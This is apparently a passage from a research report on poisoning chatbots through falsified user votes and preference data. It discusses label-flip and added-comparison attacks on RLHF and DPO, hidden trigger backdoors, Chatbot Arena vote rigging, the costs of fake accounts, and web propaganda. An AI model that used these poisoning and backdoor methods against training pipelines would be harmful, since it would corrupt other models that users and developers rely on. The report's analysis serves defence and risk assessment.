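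The attacker used another language model to write responses that closely resembled the good ones in a public dataset but mentioned the target, then added pairs that marked these responses as preferred. In HH-RLHF, 2,000 added pairs made up 4.6% of the data. Before the attack, the reward model scored a response that praised the target higher than the response people had originally chosen in 30.5% of cases. Afterwards it did so in 95.2%. For responses that criticized the target, the figure rose from 13.9% to 80.4%. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%.

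Baumgärtner and colleagues then had a language model write 32 responses to each prompt and trained it on the one with the highest reward, repeating the process three times. This is a self-consuming loop of the kind Ferbach and colleagues analysed, with a poisoned reward model in place of the users. As in the theory, the favoured responses kept becoming more common in most cases, and a single round often at least doubled their frequency.

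But the language model's first stage of training also included the attacker's responses, so it had already learned to mention the target before the reward model began to reward it for doing so. The attack became less effective when the team kept the two models' training data separate. An attacker who is an ordinary user lacks this advantage unless the company also trains its model to imitate upvoted responses.

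*PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark of how vulnerable language models are to poisoned preference data, makes a similar assumption about access. It assumes that a company mixes poisoned pairs into its clean data because it rarely knows exactly where its preference data came from. This is realistic for anyone who downloads a dataset, but less so for a company that collects votes on its own model's responses.

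### Larger models

The largest language model that Hillel and colleagues trained has 7 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. Nobody seems to have published a test that trained a larger model on malicious votes. Studies of other poisoning attacks give some idea of whether larger models would be harder to poison.

Rando and Tramèr needed about the same poisoning ratio for chatbots with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. *PoisonForge* (2026) tests models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters and reports that all were vulnerable, with no consistent relationship between size and risk. In that benchmark, poisoned fine-tuning data make a model mention a chosen name or product on one type of task. The models did so on other tasks in 0.47% of cases on average.

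*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests attacks meant to extract other people's private training data from models with 7 billion to 14 billion parameters. In one version, the attacker submits examples directly. In another, the attacker interacts with a hosted model, which is closer to a user's position. In most comparisons, neither version made the models noticeably worse at their normal work.

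So there is little reason to expect size alone to protect a model. But these studies mostly involve attackers who supply the training text, and only an experiment with votes could settle whether a larger model responds to votes differently. A larger model might be better at recognising that its answer to a strange prompt has no bearing on an ordinary question, which would make the attack of Hillel and colleagues less effective. It might also generalise more readily from a few examples, which would make the attack more effective.

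### What is within an ordinary user's reach

In simulation, attackers who could only submit prompts and votes made a small model write insecure code and weakened its preference for the truth when choosing between two statements. They could not reliably make it state new falsehoods on its own. To make a model praise or criticize a chosen company, attackers have so far needed to write the preferred responses themselves. The precise damage to safety in *SAFER* required access to the dataset and to a reward model's internals.

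Hidden triggers fall somewhere in between. If a service shows users two responses and asks which is better, a user could do everything the annotator in Rando and Tramèr's study did. But one user couldn't cast enough votes, because 5% of a small annotation project is a few weeks' work for one person, while 5% of the feedback on a popular chatbot is an enormous number of votes.

A competitor would probably most want to make the chatbot worse at everything, but that is also the least studied harm for this kind of attacker. The results without a trigger suggest that it would take a very large share of the labels. Changing the model's style might be easier. Every response has a length and a tone, so an attacker can reward rambling or flattery on ordinary prompts, and the model doesn't have to generalize from strange questions to normal ones. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o suggests that honest votes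 can contribute to such a change, but nobody seems to have tested whether a minority of malicious voters could cause it.

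## How much falsified feedback does an attack need, and what does it cost?

Papers on poisoned feedback measure the size of an attack by its share of users, its share of labels, its number of examples or its cost, and the same attack can look tiny by one measure and large by another. Suppose a service trains on a million votes, five from each of 200,000 genuine users, and a competitor adds 2,000 accounts that cast 50 votes each. The competitor's accounts are 1% of all users but supply 100,000 votes, or 9% of the labels. If paid workers need half a minute per vote and earn $10 an hour, those votes cost about $8,300.

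In general, if malicious users are a share $\phi$ of all users and each casts $k$ times as many votes as a genuine user, their share of the labels is

$$\frac{\phi k}{1-\phi+\phi k}.$$

In the example, $k$ is 10. Converting a share into a number of labels also requires the size of the dataset. One percent of HH-RLHF's 160,800 comparisons is about 1,600 labels, while 1% of the votes on a popular chatbot could be far more.

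Studies also differ in whether the attacker reverses existing labels or adds new ones, and each reversal has more effect. In the kettle example, reversing 23 of the 100 labels produced a tie. A malicious user can only add votes, and would need 46 more for the long answer to match the short answer's 73. Those 46 would be 32% of the new total of 146 labels. Most of the percentages in the literature on label flips are therefore too low, by up to a factor of two, for an attacker who is only a user.

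### The cheapest route to the same reward model

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from an attacker who already knows which false labels would do the damage, and ask whether fewer flips could produce the same reward model. Their reward model scores each output with a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the text. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference in features between the two outputs in comparison $i$, and $\theta_i$ the share of annotators who prefer the first one. The best-fitting weights $w$ satisfy

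$$\sum_i \theta_i\,\Delta_i=\sum_i \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot\Delta_i}}\,\Delta_i.$$

The labels appear only in the sum on the left. If two sets of labels give the same sum, they produce the same reward model, and the attacker can choose the cheaper set. If $d_i$ is the change the attacker originally planned for comparison $i$, the problem is to find changes $\zeta_i$ that

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_i|\zeta_i|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\zeta_i\Delta_i=\sum_i d_i\Delta_i,\qquad 0\le\theta_i+\zeta_i\le 1.$$

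This is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves routinely.

Suppose there are three comparisons and the only feature is length. The first output is longer than the second by 1, 1 and 4 units, and annotators are evenly split on each comparison. The attacker plans to raise the first output's share of the votes by 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, a total of 1.25. This adds $0.5\times1+0.5\times1+0.25\times4=2$ to the sum. Raising only the third share by 0.5 also adds $0.5\times4=2$. With 100 labels per comparison, the second attack takes 50 flips instead of 125. Both attacks raise the fitted weight on length from zero to about 0.63.

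No attack could use fewer flips, since a flip in the third comparison moves the sum four times as far as a flip in either of the others. But the first output in that comparison now wins every vote, so any further push would have to come from the other two and would take four times as many flips. Concentrating the flips in one comparison may also make the attack easier to spot, since annotators who were evenly split now agree unanimously. Wei and Zhang penalize the attacker for looking suspicious, but Kusaka and colleagues only count flips.

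The theory also gives a minimum cost for any equivalent attack. Only part of the planned change can affect the reward model, and the minimum is the sum of that part's squared entries divided by its largest entry. In the example, this part is $(\tfrac19,\tfrac19,\tfrac49)$ and the minimum is exactly 0.5. A company can use the same formula to calculate how far a given number of untrusted labels could push its reward model.

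A real reward model has thousands of features, and the cheaper labels have to match the sum for each one. If there are no more comparisons than features, usually only the original plan matches them all, and the attacker saves nothing. Extra comparisons create alternatives, and in tests on synthetic data, savings appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Kusaka and colleagues prove that adding features to a reward model with fixed features never makes the attack cheaper.

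They then tried the method on real preference data. The original attack, *RLHFPoison*, reversed 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers. They trained whole language models with DPO, so the features could change during training, although the theory behind the method assumes they stay fixed.

| Dataset | Model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Increase in answer length, original → cheaper attack |
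|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% → 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% → 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% → 40% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% → 127% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% → 87% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% → 27% |

The savings rise steadily with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. On a third dataset, which had fewer training comparisons than features, the method saved nothing.

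The reduced attack was supposed to have the same effect as the original, but on HH-RLHF it lost between a fifth and a half of that effect. The main results also don't compare it with the original attack using 30% fewer flips, so it's hard to say how much choosing the labels carefully helped. Even at best, the saving in flips is modest. On HH-RLHF, the original attack needed about 8,000 flips and the reduced one still needed 5,600 to 6,400.

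In theory, the reduction could be much larger when training also changes the features, because in the worst case the attacker has to match only one number instead of thousands. Kusaka and colleagues call this estimate conservative from the defender's side. It counts an attack as successful if the attacker's reward model is one of several that fit the labels equally well, even though training might produce a different one.

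### Flipping whole labels

The linear programme lets the attacker change a share of votes by any fraction. If each comparison has only one label, the attacker must either flip it or leave it, so Kusaka and colleagues have to round the programme's solution. With enough data, rounding changed the predicted preferences by only about a tenth as much as the attack itself did. Yang and colleagues instead search directly for whole flips, in DPO with a log-linear model.

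They rely on the fixed shift mentioned earlier. During training, an honest label pushes the model's weights towards the response that the annotator preferred, with a strength equal to the probability $q$ that the model currently gives to the opposite choice. The flipped label pushes the other way with strength $1-q$. The gap between the two pushes is $q+(1-q)=1$ at every stage of training. Flipping label $i$ therefore always changes the slope of the loss by

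$$v_i=o_i\,\beta\,\Delta\psi_i,$$

where $\Delta\psi_i$ is the difference in features between the two responses, $o_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which one the annotator preferred, and $\beta$ is a constant in DPO's loss.

Let $g^\dagger$ be the slope of the clean loss at the weights the attacker wants. Training will stop at those weights if the flips cancel that slope, so the attacker needs the smallest set of labels whose shifts, each a vector with many entries, add up to $-g^\dagger$. Even deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

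Yang and colleagues propose two algorithms. The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack looks for the set that minimises

$$\Big\|\sum_{i\in F}v_i+g^\dagger\Big\|^2+M^2\,|F|,$$

where $|F|$ is the number of flips and $M$ is a penalty. To make the search manageable, it first allows any whole number of flips per label, including two or minus one, and uses established methods for finding nearby points on a grid. A large enough $M$ provably rules out impossible answers such as flipping one label twice. A small enough $M$ provably makes the smallest successful set the best answer. These two requirements can conflict. In a test with 20 labels, 5 of which the attacker had to find, the second guarantee held up to about $M=0.68$ and the first began only at 1.69. In practice, the algorithm found nearly all the right labels at low penalties and missed more and more of them above 0.68.

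The Binary Matching Pursuit Attack is greedy. At each step, it picks the label whose shift is closest in direction to what remains of the target, then subtracts that shift. It stops when it reaches its limit on flips or gets close enough to the target. Yang and colleagues prove that it finds the right set of labels if the shifts point in sufficiently different directions. In a test with 200 labels, the proof covered attacks of up to three flips. The algorithm still did well with more flips, though its accuracy gradually declined.

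On 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both algorithms found all seven labels flipped in the intended attack. The greedy one took about a seventh of a millisecond and the other took 0.69 seconds. The model trained on the flipped labels ended up far closer to the attacker's target than to the clean model. However, Yang and colleagues had created the target by flipping those seven labels, 14% of the total, so they knew a solution existed. The experiment shows that an attacker can quickly find a small set of flips if there is one, but not that a small set is enough to make a chatbot rude or careless.

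Their limits on what an attacker can do may be more useful. No flip can change the slope by more than $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the slope at the target has length 20, that is 100 flips. They also derive certificates, which are conditions under which no attack with $K$ flips can reach a given target, whatever algorithm it uses. One such condition is

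$$\|g^\dagger\|-\varepsilon>\sqrt{K}\,\|V\|,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker will accept and $\|V\|$ measures how strongly the shifts can reinforce one another. If the condition fails, an attack may or may not exist.

The slope $g^\dagger$ is a sum over all the honest comparisons, plus a term for staying close to the original model. If a company collects twice as much data of the same kind, the sum doubles, and the minimum number of flips roughly doubles too. In this model, then, the attacker needs to flip a roughly fixed share of the labels.

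### Adding new comparisons

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds comparisons to a clean dataset, as a malicious user might. Unlike an ordinary user, this attacker can also produce any pair of responses it needs, down to the exact difference in their features.

For RLHF on single responses, they construct an attack that reaches the target reward model with at most

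$$\frac{\lambda\|\omega^\dagger\|^2+2\bar n\,\|\omega^\dagger\|}{0.28}$$

added comparisons, rounded up. Here $\omega^\dagger$ is the target reward model's list of weights, $\bar n$ is the number of clean comparisons, and $\lambda$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. If the target weights have length 1 and the penalty is negligible, this comes to about seven false comparisons for every honest one. An attacker who could supply that much would hardly need a theorem. The formula covers the worst case, however, and the real requirement could be far lower. If the clean data already favour the target, it can even be zero.

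Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the attacker needs to add a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to the original dataset. The proportional growth is in the upper bounds, though, which say how many comparisons are enough. The lower bound, which exists only for DPO, is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\left(\|\theta^\dagger-\theta_\mu\|-\sqrt{\varepsilon'}\right)^2-\bar n,$$

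where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_\mu$ are the weights of the target and of the original model, and $\varepsilon'$ is the error the attacker will accept. This bound falls as the clean dataset grows. If $\lambda$ is 1, the two models are 10 units apart and the attacker accepts no error, it equals about 360 minus the number of clean comparisons. For a company with a thousand honest votes it is negative and rules nothing out. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is meaningful only for a distant target or a small clean dataset.

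They also conclude that DPO resists an attack better than RLHF does when the target is far from the original model, because DPO tends to stay near its starting point. That would fit the weak results for DPO in some of the experiments on language models. But the comparison rests on the same lower bound, so it too is weak evidence about a company with plenty of honest data.

### Does the number matter, or the share?

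In the curation theory, only the attackers' share of the crowd matters, so a crowd ten times as large needs ten times as many attackers to spoil the model. Experiments on backdoors seem to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 of these documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

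Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Adding more clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. Poisoned votes can also work when heavily diluted. When Hillel and colleagues cut the poisoned share of their false-news data from 10% to about 1%, the attack remained almost as effective in the multiple-choice test.

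The two sets of results fit together once one asks what the honest data are about. If an attacker adds $m$ votes for the long kettle answer, the best-fitting reward gap is

$$\ln\frac{73}{27+m},$$

which reaches zero at $m=46$. With ten times as many honest votes on kettles, the attacker needs 460. But a million honest votes on tax law don't appear in the formula at all. They may have some indirect effect, because a neural network uses many of the same parameters for both subjects, but they don't directly contradict the false votes. What counts is the attacker's share of the feedback on the same question.

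For a trigger phrase that nobody else uses, that share is 100%, however large the dataset is. The attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the pattern, and this number seems to depend little on the rest of the data. Souly and colleagues suggest that learning takes a certain number of successive training steps that include poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues similarly explain the effect of their votes by suggesting that each poisoned example pushes the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback mostly pushes in unrelated directions and so can't cancel it. Their ordinary examples came from a general-purpose dataset, which probably contained little about the stock-market news they were planting.

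In the curation theory, by contrast, false selections compete with honest ones. The next model imitates the whole pool of selected outputs, so a bad picture can become more common only if others become less common. A competitor that wants to make a rival's model worse at everything therefore has to outweigh honest feedback on every subject, which takes more false selections the more popular the rival is. Damaging the model on one obscure subject might take only a few hundred, even against a very large service.

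A few hundred is still a guess, because nobody seems to have tested votes against a large body of honest feedback on the same subject. The backdoor studies also give the attacker an advantage by letting them write the poisoned text. Anthropic, which took part in the pretraining study, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours they trigger as low-stakes. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the backdoor gradually weakened as they continued training on clean text. A company that keeps collecting honest feedback might undo some of the damage in the same way.

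### What accounts and votes cost

Fake accounts are cheap. Most online platforms ask new users to confirm a code sent by text message, and according to *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a thriving market sells these confirmations. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index that tracks their prices for more than 500 platforms. Min (2025) reported prices starting at 8 cents when the index came out in December 2025. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of $1.02 for WhatsApp, 89 cents for Telegram, 12 cents for Amazon, 10 cents for Instagram and 8 cents for Facebook.

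At 10 cents each, the 2,000 accounts in the opening example would cost $200, compared with $8,300 for labour. But these prices are for accounts on social networks, messaging services and shops. A chatbot company could require more than a text message, such as a paid subscription. At $20 a month, 2,000 accounts would cost $40,000 a month. Confirming a phone number also doesn't ensure that the platform will trust the account's votes or use them in training.

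The best figures on how many false votes an attack needs come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by their scores. The attacker's task is similar enough to be informative, although rigging the ranking doesn't alter any model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulates an attack on the ranking using the site's past votes. The attacker guesses which model wrote each answer and votes only when the target model appears. In the study, simple word counts were enough to identify the model with about 95% accuracy.

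| Goal | False votes | Compared with the model's honest votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push GPT-4o mini from 4th to 5th | 163 | 0.8% | 10,000 |
| Push ChatGPT-4o from 1st to 2nd | 557 | 3.8% | 35,000 |
| Raise Gemini 1.5 Pro from 2nd to 1st | 696 | 3.5% | 45,000 |
| Raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 6.6% | 206,000 |

These numbers are tiny compared with the millions of votes on the whole site, but they are up to several percent of the honest votes on the target model, which is again the more relevant share. The attacker must submit more than 60 prompts for every vote, because the site picks the two models at random and the target seldom comes up. At half a minute per prompt and $10 an hour, the most ambitious attack in the table would take about 1,700 hours and cost $17,000, although the votes alone would take only 26 hours.

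An attacker can waste less effort by voting on every pair of answers. The models' scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also move the target up or down. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025), 20,000 false votes raised a model by about four places if the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target, and by about ten if it voted on every pair. That test assumed the attacker knew which model had written each answer.

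Rankings based on more votes are somewhat harder to manipulate. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) describes manipulation as feasible on boards with around 100,000 votes, such as those for coding and search, but predicts that the main text board, with over 5 million, would require more false votes.

Malicious users on a rival's own service have an easier job than leaderboard riggers in one respect. The target wrote every answer they see, so they don't need to identify the model or skip any prompts. But they usually can't tell when they have submitted enough false feedback, whereas someone rigging a leaderboard can check the public ranking after each batch of votes and stop once the goal is reached. A careful attacker would therefore have to submit more feedback than necessary.

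### How countermeasures change the price

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on how fast users can vote and a system for detecting malicious users when the researchers reported the problem in August 2024. It then began adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test to tell people from programs. The researchers conclude that these measures substantially raise the cost of an attack. *Leaderboard Hacking* also recommends blocking people who submit prompts without voting, which would affect an attacker who submits 60 prompts for each vote. That rule would be useless on an ordinary chatbot, where nearly everyone submits prompts without voting.

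Some of these measures raise the price of an attack much more than others. In the opening example, a limit of five votes per account would force the attacker to use 20,000 accounts instead of 2,000 to cast 100,000 votes, which adds only $1,800 at 10 cents per account. Bot protection adds more because it makes the attacker pay for human time, which is most of the cost. Detection can add the most. If the platform discards a share $s$ of the false votes, the attacker needs $1/(1-s)$ times as many, so a filter that catches 90% of them raises the price tenfold.

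Nine percent of the labels would probably not be enough to reverse what a model learns from its users. In the earlier example with two kinds of output, malicious voters who always chose the worse one needed a third of the labels. On a service with a million honest votes, an attacker would therefore need 500,000 false votes, or about $42,000 of labour at the same rates. With 100 million honest votes, the attacker would need 50 million false ones, at $4.2 million. A large technology company could afford that, but the work would take about 200 full-time workers a year, and the company would have to rely on all of them to keep quiet.

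## Who would do this, and has anyone done it?

There seems to be no public record of one AI developer poisoning another's user feedback. Nobody appears to have accused a named company of it, although AI companies have recently accused one another of many other things. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because a target might blame its own mistakes for the damage, or might discover an attack but not want to reveal how easily outsiders could influence its model.

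But people have fed false feedback to other systems that learn from their users, and in one case a large company did it to a direct competitor.

### Google's clicks and Bing's results

In December 2010, about 20 Google engineers took laptops home and used them to give misleading feedback to Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Google suspected that Microsoft was tracking what people clicked on in Google's results, through Internet Explorer and a Bing toolbar, and using those clicks to improve Bing's rankings. To test this, according to Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results*, Google made up about 100 searches that hardly anyone would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and forced an irrelevant page to the top of its own results for each. The engineers then searched for these terms in Internet Explorer and clicked on the planted pages.

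They started on 17 December. By 31 December, some of the planted pages were appearing on Bing for the same nonsense words. Microsoft didn't deny using the clicks. In Bing's *Setting the record straight* (2011), Yusuf Mehdi, a senior vice president, said the clicks were one of about 1,000 signals and called the experiment a "honeypot" attack and a type of click fraud.

The closest known precedent for the attack that Wei and Zhang describe is Google's attempt to prove that Bing was copying it. Google employees did only what any user could do, and their false choices changed Bing within two weeks. But they chose words that no real user would search for, so they did Bing's customers no harm, and Google announced what it had done.

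Only seven to nine of the experiment's 100 planted results showed up on Bing, even though those searches had little or no honest feedback to compete with. Google said it didn't know why the others hadn't appeared. Search Engine Land suggests that Bing relied on Google's clicks mainly when it had few other signals, and it had plenty for popular subjects. An attacker trying to spoil the results for "car insurance" would have had a much harder time.

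### Spammers, trolls and hoteliers

The clearest case of mass false feedback comes from email. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam". In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on abuse, wrote that some of the most advanced groups of spammers had reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead the filter. Google had seen at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google had the logs, so this is good evidence that people will organise mass false feedback when money is at stake. But the spammers wanted to get their own messages through, and had no particular interest in making Gmail worse for everyone.

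Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a better-known but less useful example. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of people. The attackers were apparently doing it for fun. Many of the worst posts came from a function that repeated what a user had typed, so it's hard to tell how much Tay had learned from the attackers.

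Competitors have a more obvious motive in recommender systems and review sites, where ratings affect which products people see. Researchers call it a "nuke" attack when someone gives an item false low ratings to push it down. In *Promotional Reviews* (2014), Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier looked for signs of this among hotels by comparing TripAdvisor, where anyone could post a review, with Expedia, where only people who had booked a room could. Hotels whose neighbours had the most to gain from faking reviews had relatively more negative reviews on TripAdvisor. The comparison can't show which reviews were fake, but it suggests that businesses do post fake reviews of their rivals when a feedback channel is open to everyone.

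### Fake accounts on a rival's service

AI companies have apparently already built the networks of accounts that such an attack would need, though for a different purpose. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. They allegedly trained their own models on Claude's answers, a process called distillation. One network of resellers managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

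Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese developers of further campaigns. The table shows five of them.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
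| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

Several of these networks had more than the 2,000 accounts in the earlier example of an attack. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign had nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account, which is more than any ordinary user would produce. In one instance, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests over ten days from 5,380 accounts, or only about six a day per account if they were spread evenly.

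Moonshot's use of those requests resembles the first step of Wei and Zhang's attack. According to Anthropic, the requests came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. Moonshot showed them Claude's answers instead and saved at least some of the exchanges. A company in that position could learn which of a rival's outputs people like by watching how its customers react. MiniMax may have been even better placed to learn this. Anthropic believes MiniMax set up a shell company to resell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which would let it observe people who had deliberately chosen those models.

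But Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these companies gave Claude false feedback. They wanted its best answers. DeepSeek and Zhipu used Claude as a kind of reward model to grade text, and would have suffered if its judgement had got worse. Thousands of accounts also don't necessarily produce thousands of ratings that count, because software that sends requests to a model doesn't normally rate the replies.

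These are one company's accusations against its competitors, and Anthropic also used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips, which it has long supported. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims. But OpenAI made similar allegations to a committee of the US House of Representatives, according to Liu (2026) in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) describes a warning that American agencies issued on 8 September.

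### Poisoning the web instead

Most people who want to influence a language model today do it by publishing text. Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so a false page can affect their answers without any training. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. In less than 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. A day is too short to train and release a new model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a search.

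Some people do this as a protest. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI has gained 46,000 followers since January 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Its members post false stories in the hope that AI companies will collect them. For a while, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo included the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, after posts making that claim had circulated. Reddit has left the group alone because it considers the posts satire. Many people in the wider movement object to companies training on creative work without permission, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. They have little reason to care which company's model gets worse.

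Businesses do care what chatbots say. Stokel-Walker's *Companies are getting AI chatbots to smear their competitors* describes a test in which Hard Numbers, a media relations agency, asked chatbots 50 questions about whether there were reasons not to choose a particular piece of business software. The agency found that content from a competitor had influenced 70% of the answers. One source was a critical review of folk CRM, a tool for managing customer relationships, on the website of its competitor OnePageCRM. OnePageCRM says the page's claims are accurate and based on folk's own documentation. The 70% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary questions, because asking for reasons not to buy something invites criticism, and competitors are the most likely to have published it.

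Publishing of this kind can be very cheap. A post by aritang describes a test by Chinese reporters in which an industry insider bought a tool for 39.9 yuan, or about $5. The tool wrote more than ten articles praising an imaginary wristband with "quantum entanglement sensing", included made-up customer reviews, and automatically posted the articles through existing social media accounts.

Marketers disagree about how well this works against a rival. Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?* quotes one who warns that competitors can "trash your reputation" in ChatGPT's answers, and another who thinks an established brand is far harder to damage than people assume, because chatbots combine many sources. A paid bad review can look the same as an honest one, so it's hard to know how often companies try this.

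Text that reaches the training data could have a longer-lasting effect, but it has to get there first. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment under a web page would end up in a model's training data. They didn't post anything on real sites. Instead, they examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. They replaced existing comments with propaganda, then ran the pages through the software that prepares text for an open training dataset. The propaganda survived text extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived also passed the filters. The overall probability for a page picked at random is therefore

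$$0.034\times0.719\times0.055\approx0.0013,$$

or about one in 750. Souly and colleagues' backdoors needed 250 poisoned documents, so an attacker aiming for that number would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those would have no comment section and could simply be skipped, which leaves about 6,300 comments to post. That is well within the reach of automated software, although websites' own spam protection would stop some of them, and the estimate doesn't account for this.

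Graf and colleagues then trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included small amounts of propaganda favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

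| Share of training text that was propaganda | Largest model after pretraining | Same model after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even tiny amounts of the propaganda clearly changed what the model learned from the web. But instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer questions and follow requests, removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40% of it at the highest dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Commercial models are much larger still, so this is somewhat reassuring about brand propaganda in comments, but it provides little evidence about hidden triggers.

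The lower doses are probably more realistic. Graf and colleagues point out that comments could reach 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, about twice Wikipedia's share of one open dataset. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it. The planted comments also averaged only 37.5 words. If a typical page had 750 words, they would make up about 0.007% of the text, which is between the two smaller doses in the table.

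Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a particular claim has good reasons to publish it on the web rather than try to plant it through feedback. They can write the text themselves instead of having to get the model to generate it, and if the chatbot searches the web, they can check within hours whether it repeats the claim. A company that publishes a critical comparison of a competitor's product under its own name also may not be doing anything wrong.

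An AI developer that wants to harm one rival might choose false feedback mainly because it goes to a single company. Poisoned web text could also reach other developers, probably including the attacker, because they all collect text from much the same web.

### What a competitor would gain and lose

A developer might win some of a rival's customers by making the rival's chatbot worse. The attack could cost far less than training a better model. Even the 50 million false votes in the earlier example would cost about $4.2 million. The rival would have trouble proving that the votes were dishonest, and more trouble proving who paid for them.

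The trouble is that the attacker pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other competitor. Let $L$ be the revenue the target would lose if the attack worked, $p$ the probability that it works, and $s$ the share of the departing customers who choose the attacker. If the attack costs $C$, and the attacker would lose $D$ if exposed, which happens with probability $q$, the expected profit is roughly

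$$p\,s\,L-C-q\,D.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the attack has a 20% chance of success, that success would cost the target $100 million, and that the attacker would gain a share $s$ of 30% of the departing customers. The attacker's expected gain is $6 million, or $1.8 million after paying $4.2 million for the votes. A 5% chance of a scandal that costs $50 million subtracts another $2.5 million, leaving an expected loss of $0.7 million. With only two companies in the market, $s$ would be close to 1 and the same attack would be worth about $13 million. Poisoning therefore makes most sense in a market with two dominant companies, and less in one as crowded as the market for general-purpose chatbots.

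The attacker would also struggle to estimate $p$. Google could check whether its clicks had worked by searching Bing for "hiybbprqag". A company trying to make a chatbot slightly worse at everything would have to wait for the next model, perhaps for months, and then work out whether its attack had caused any decline it saw. It might spend $4 million and never learn whether the attack had worked.

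Accounts on a rival's service are more valuable for copying its model than for damaging it, and Anthropic's accusations suggest that some developers prefer to copy. Copying improves the attacker's own product, and the attacker can measure the improvement straight away. A company that copies a rival also needs the rival's model to stay good. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's written reasoning to train three versions of its Qwen models. If Alibaba had poisoned Claude at the same time, it might have passed some of the damage on to Qwen. Developers that don't deliberately copy one another still face a milder form of this risk, because the web data they train on can include a rival model's output.

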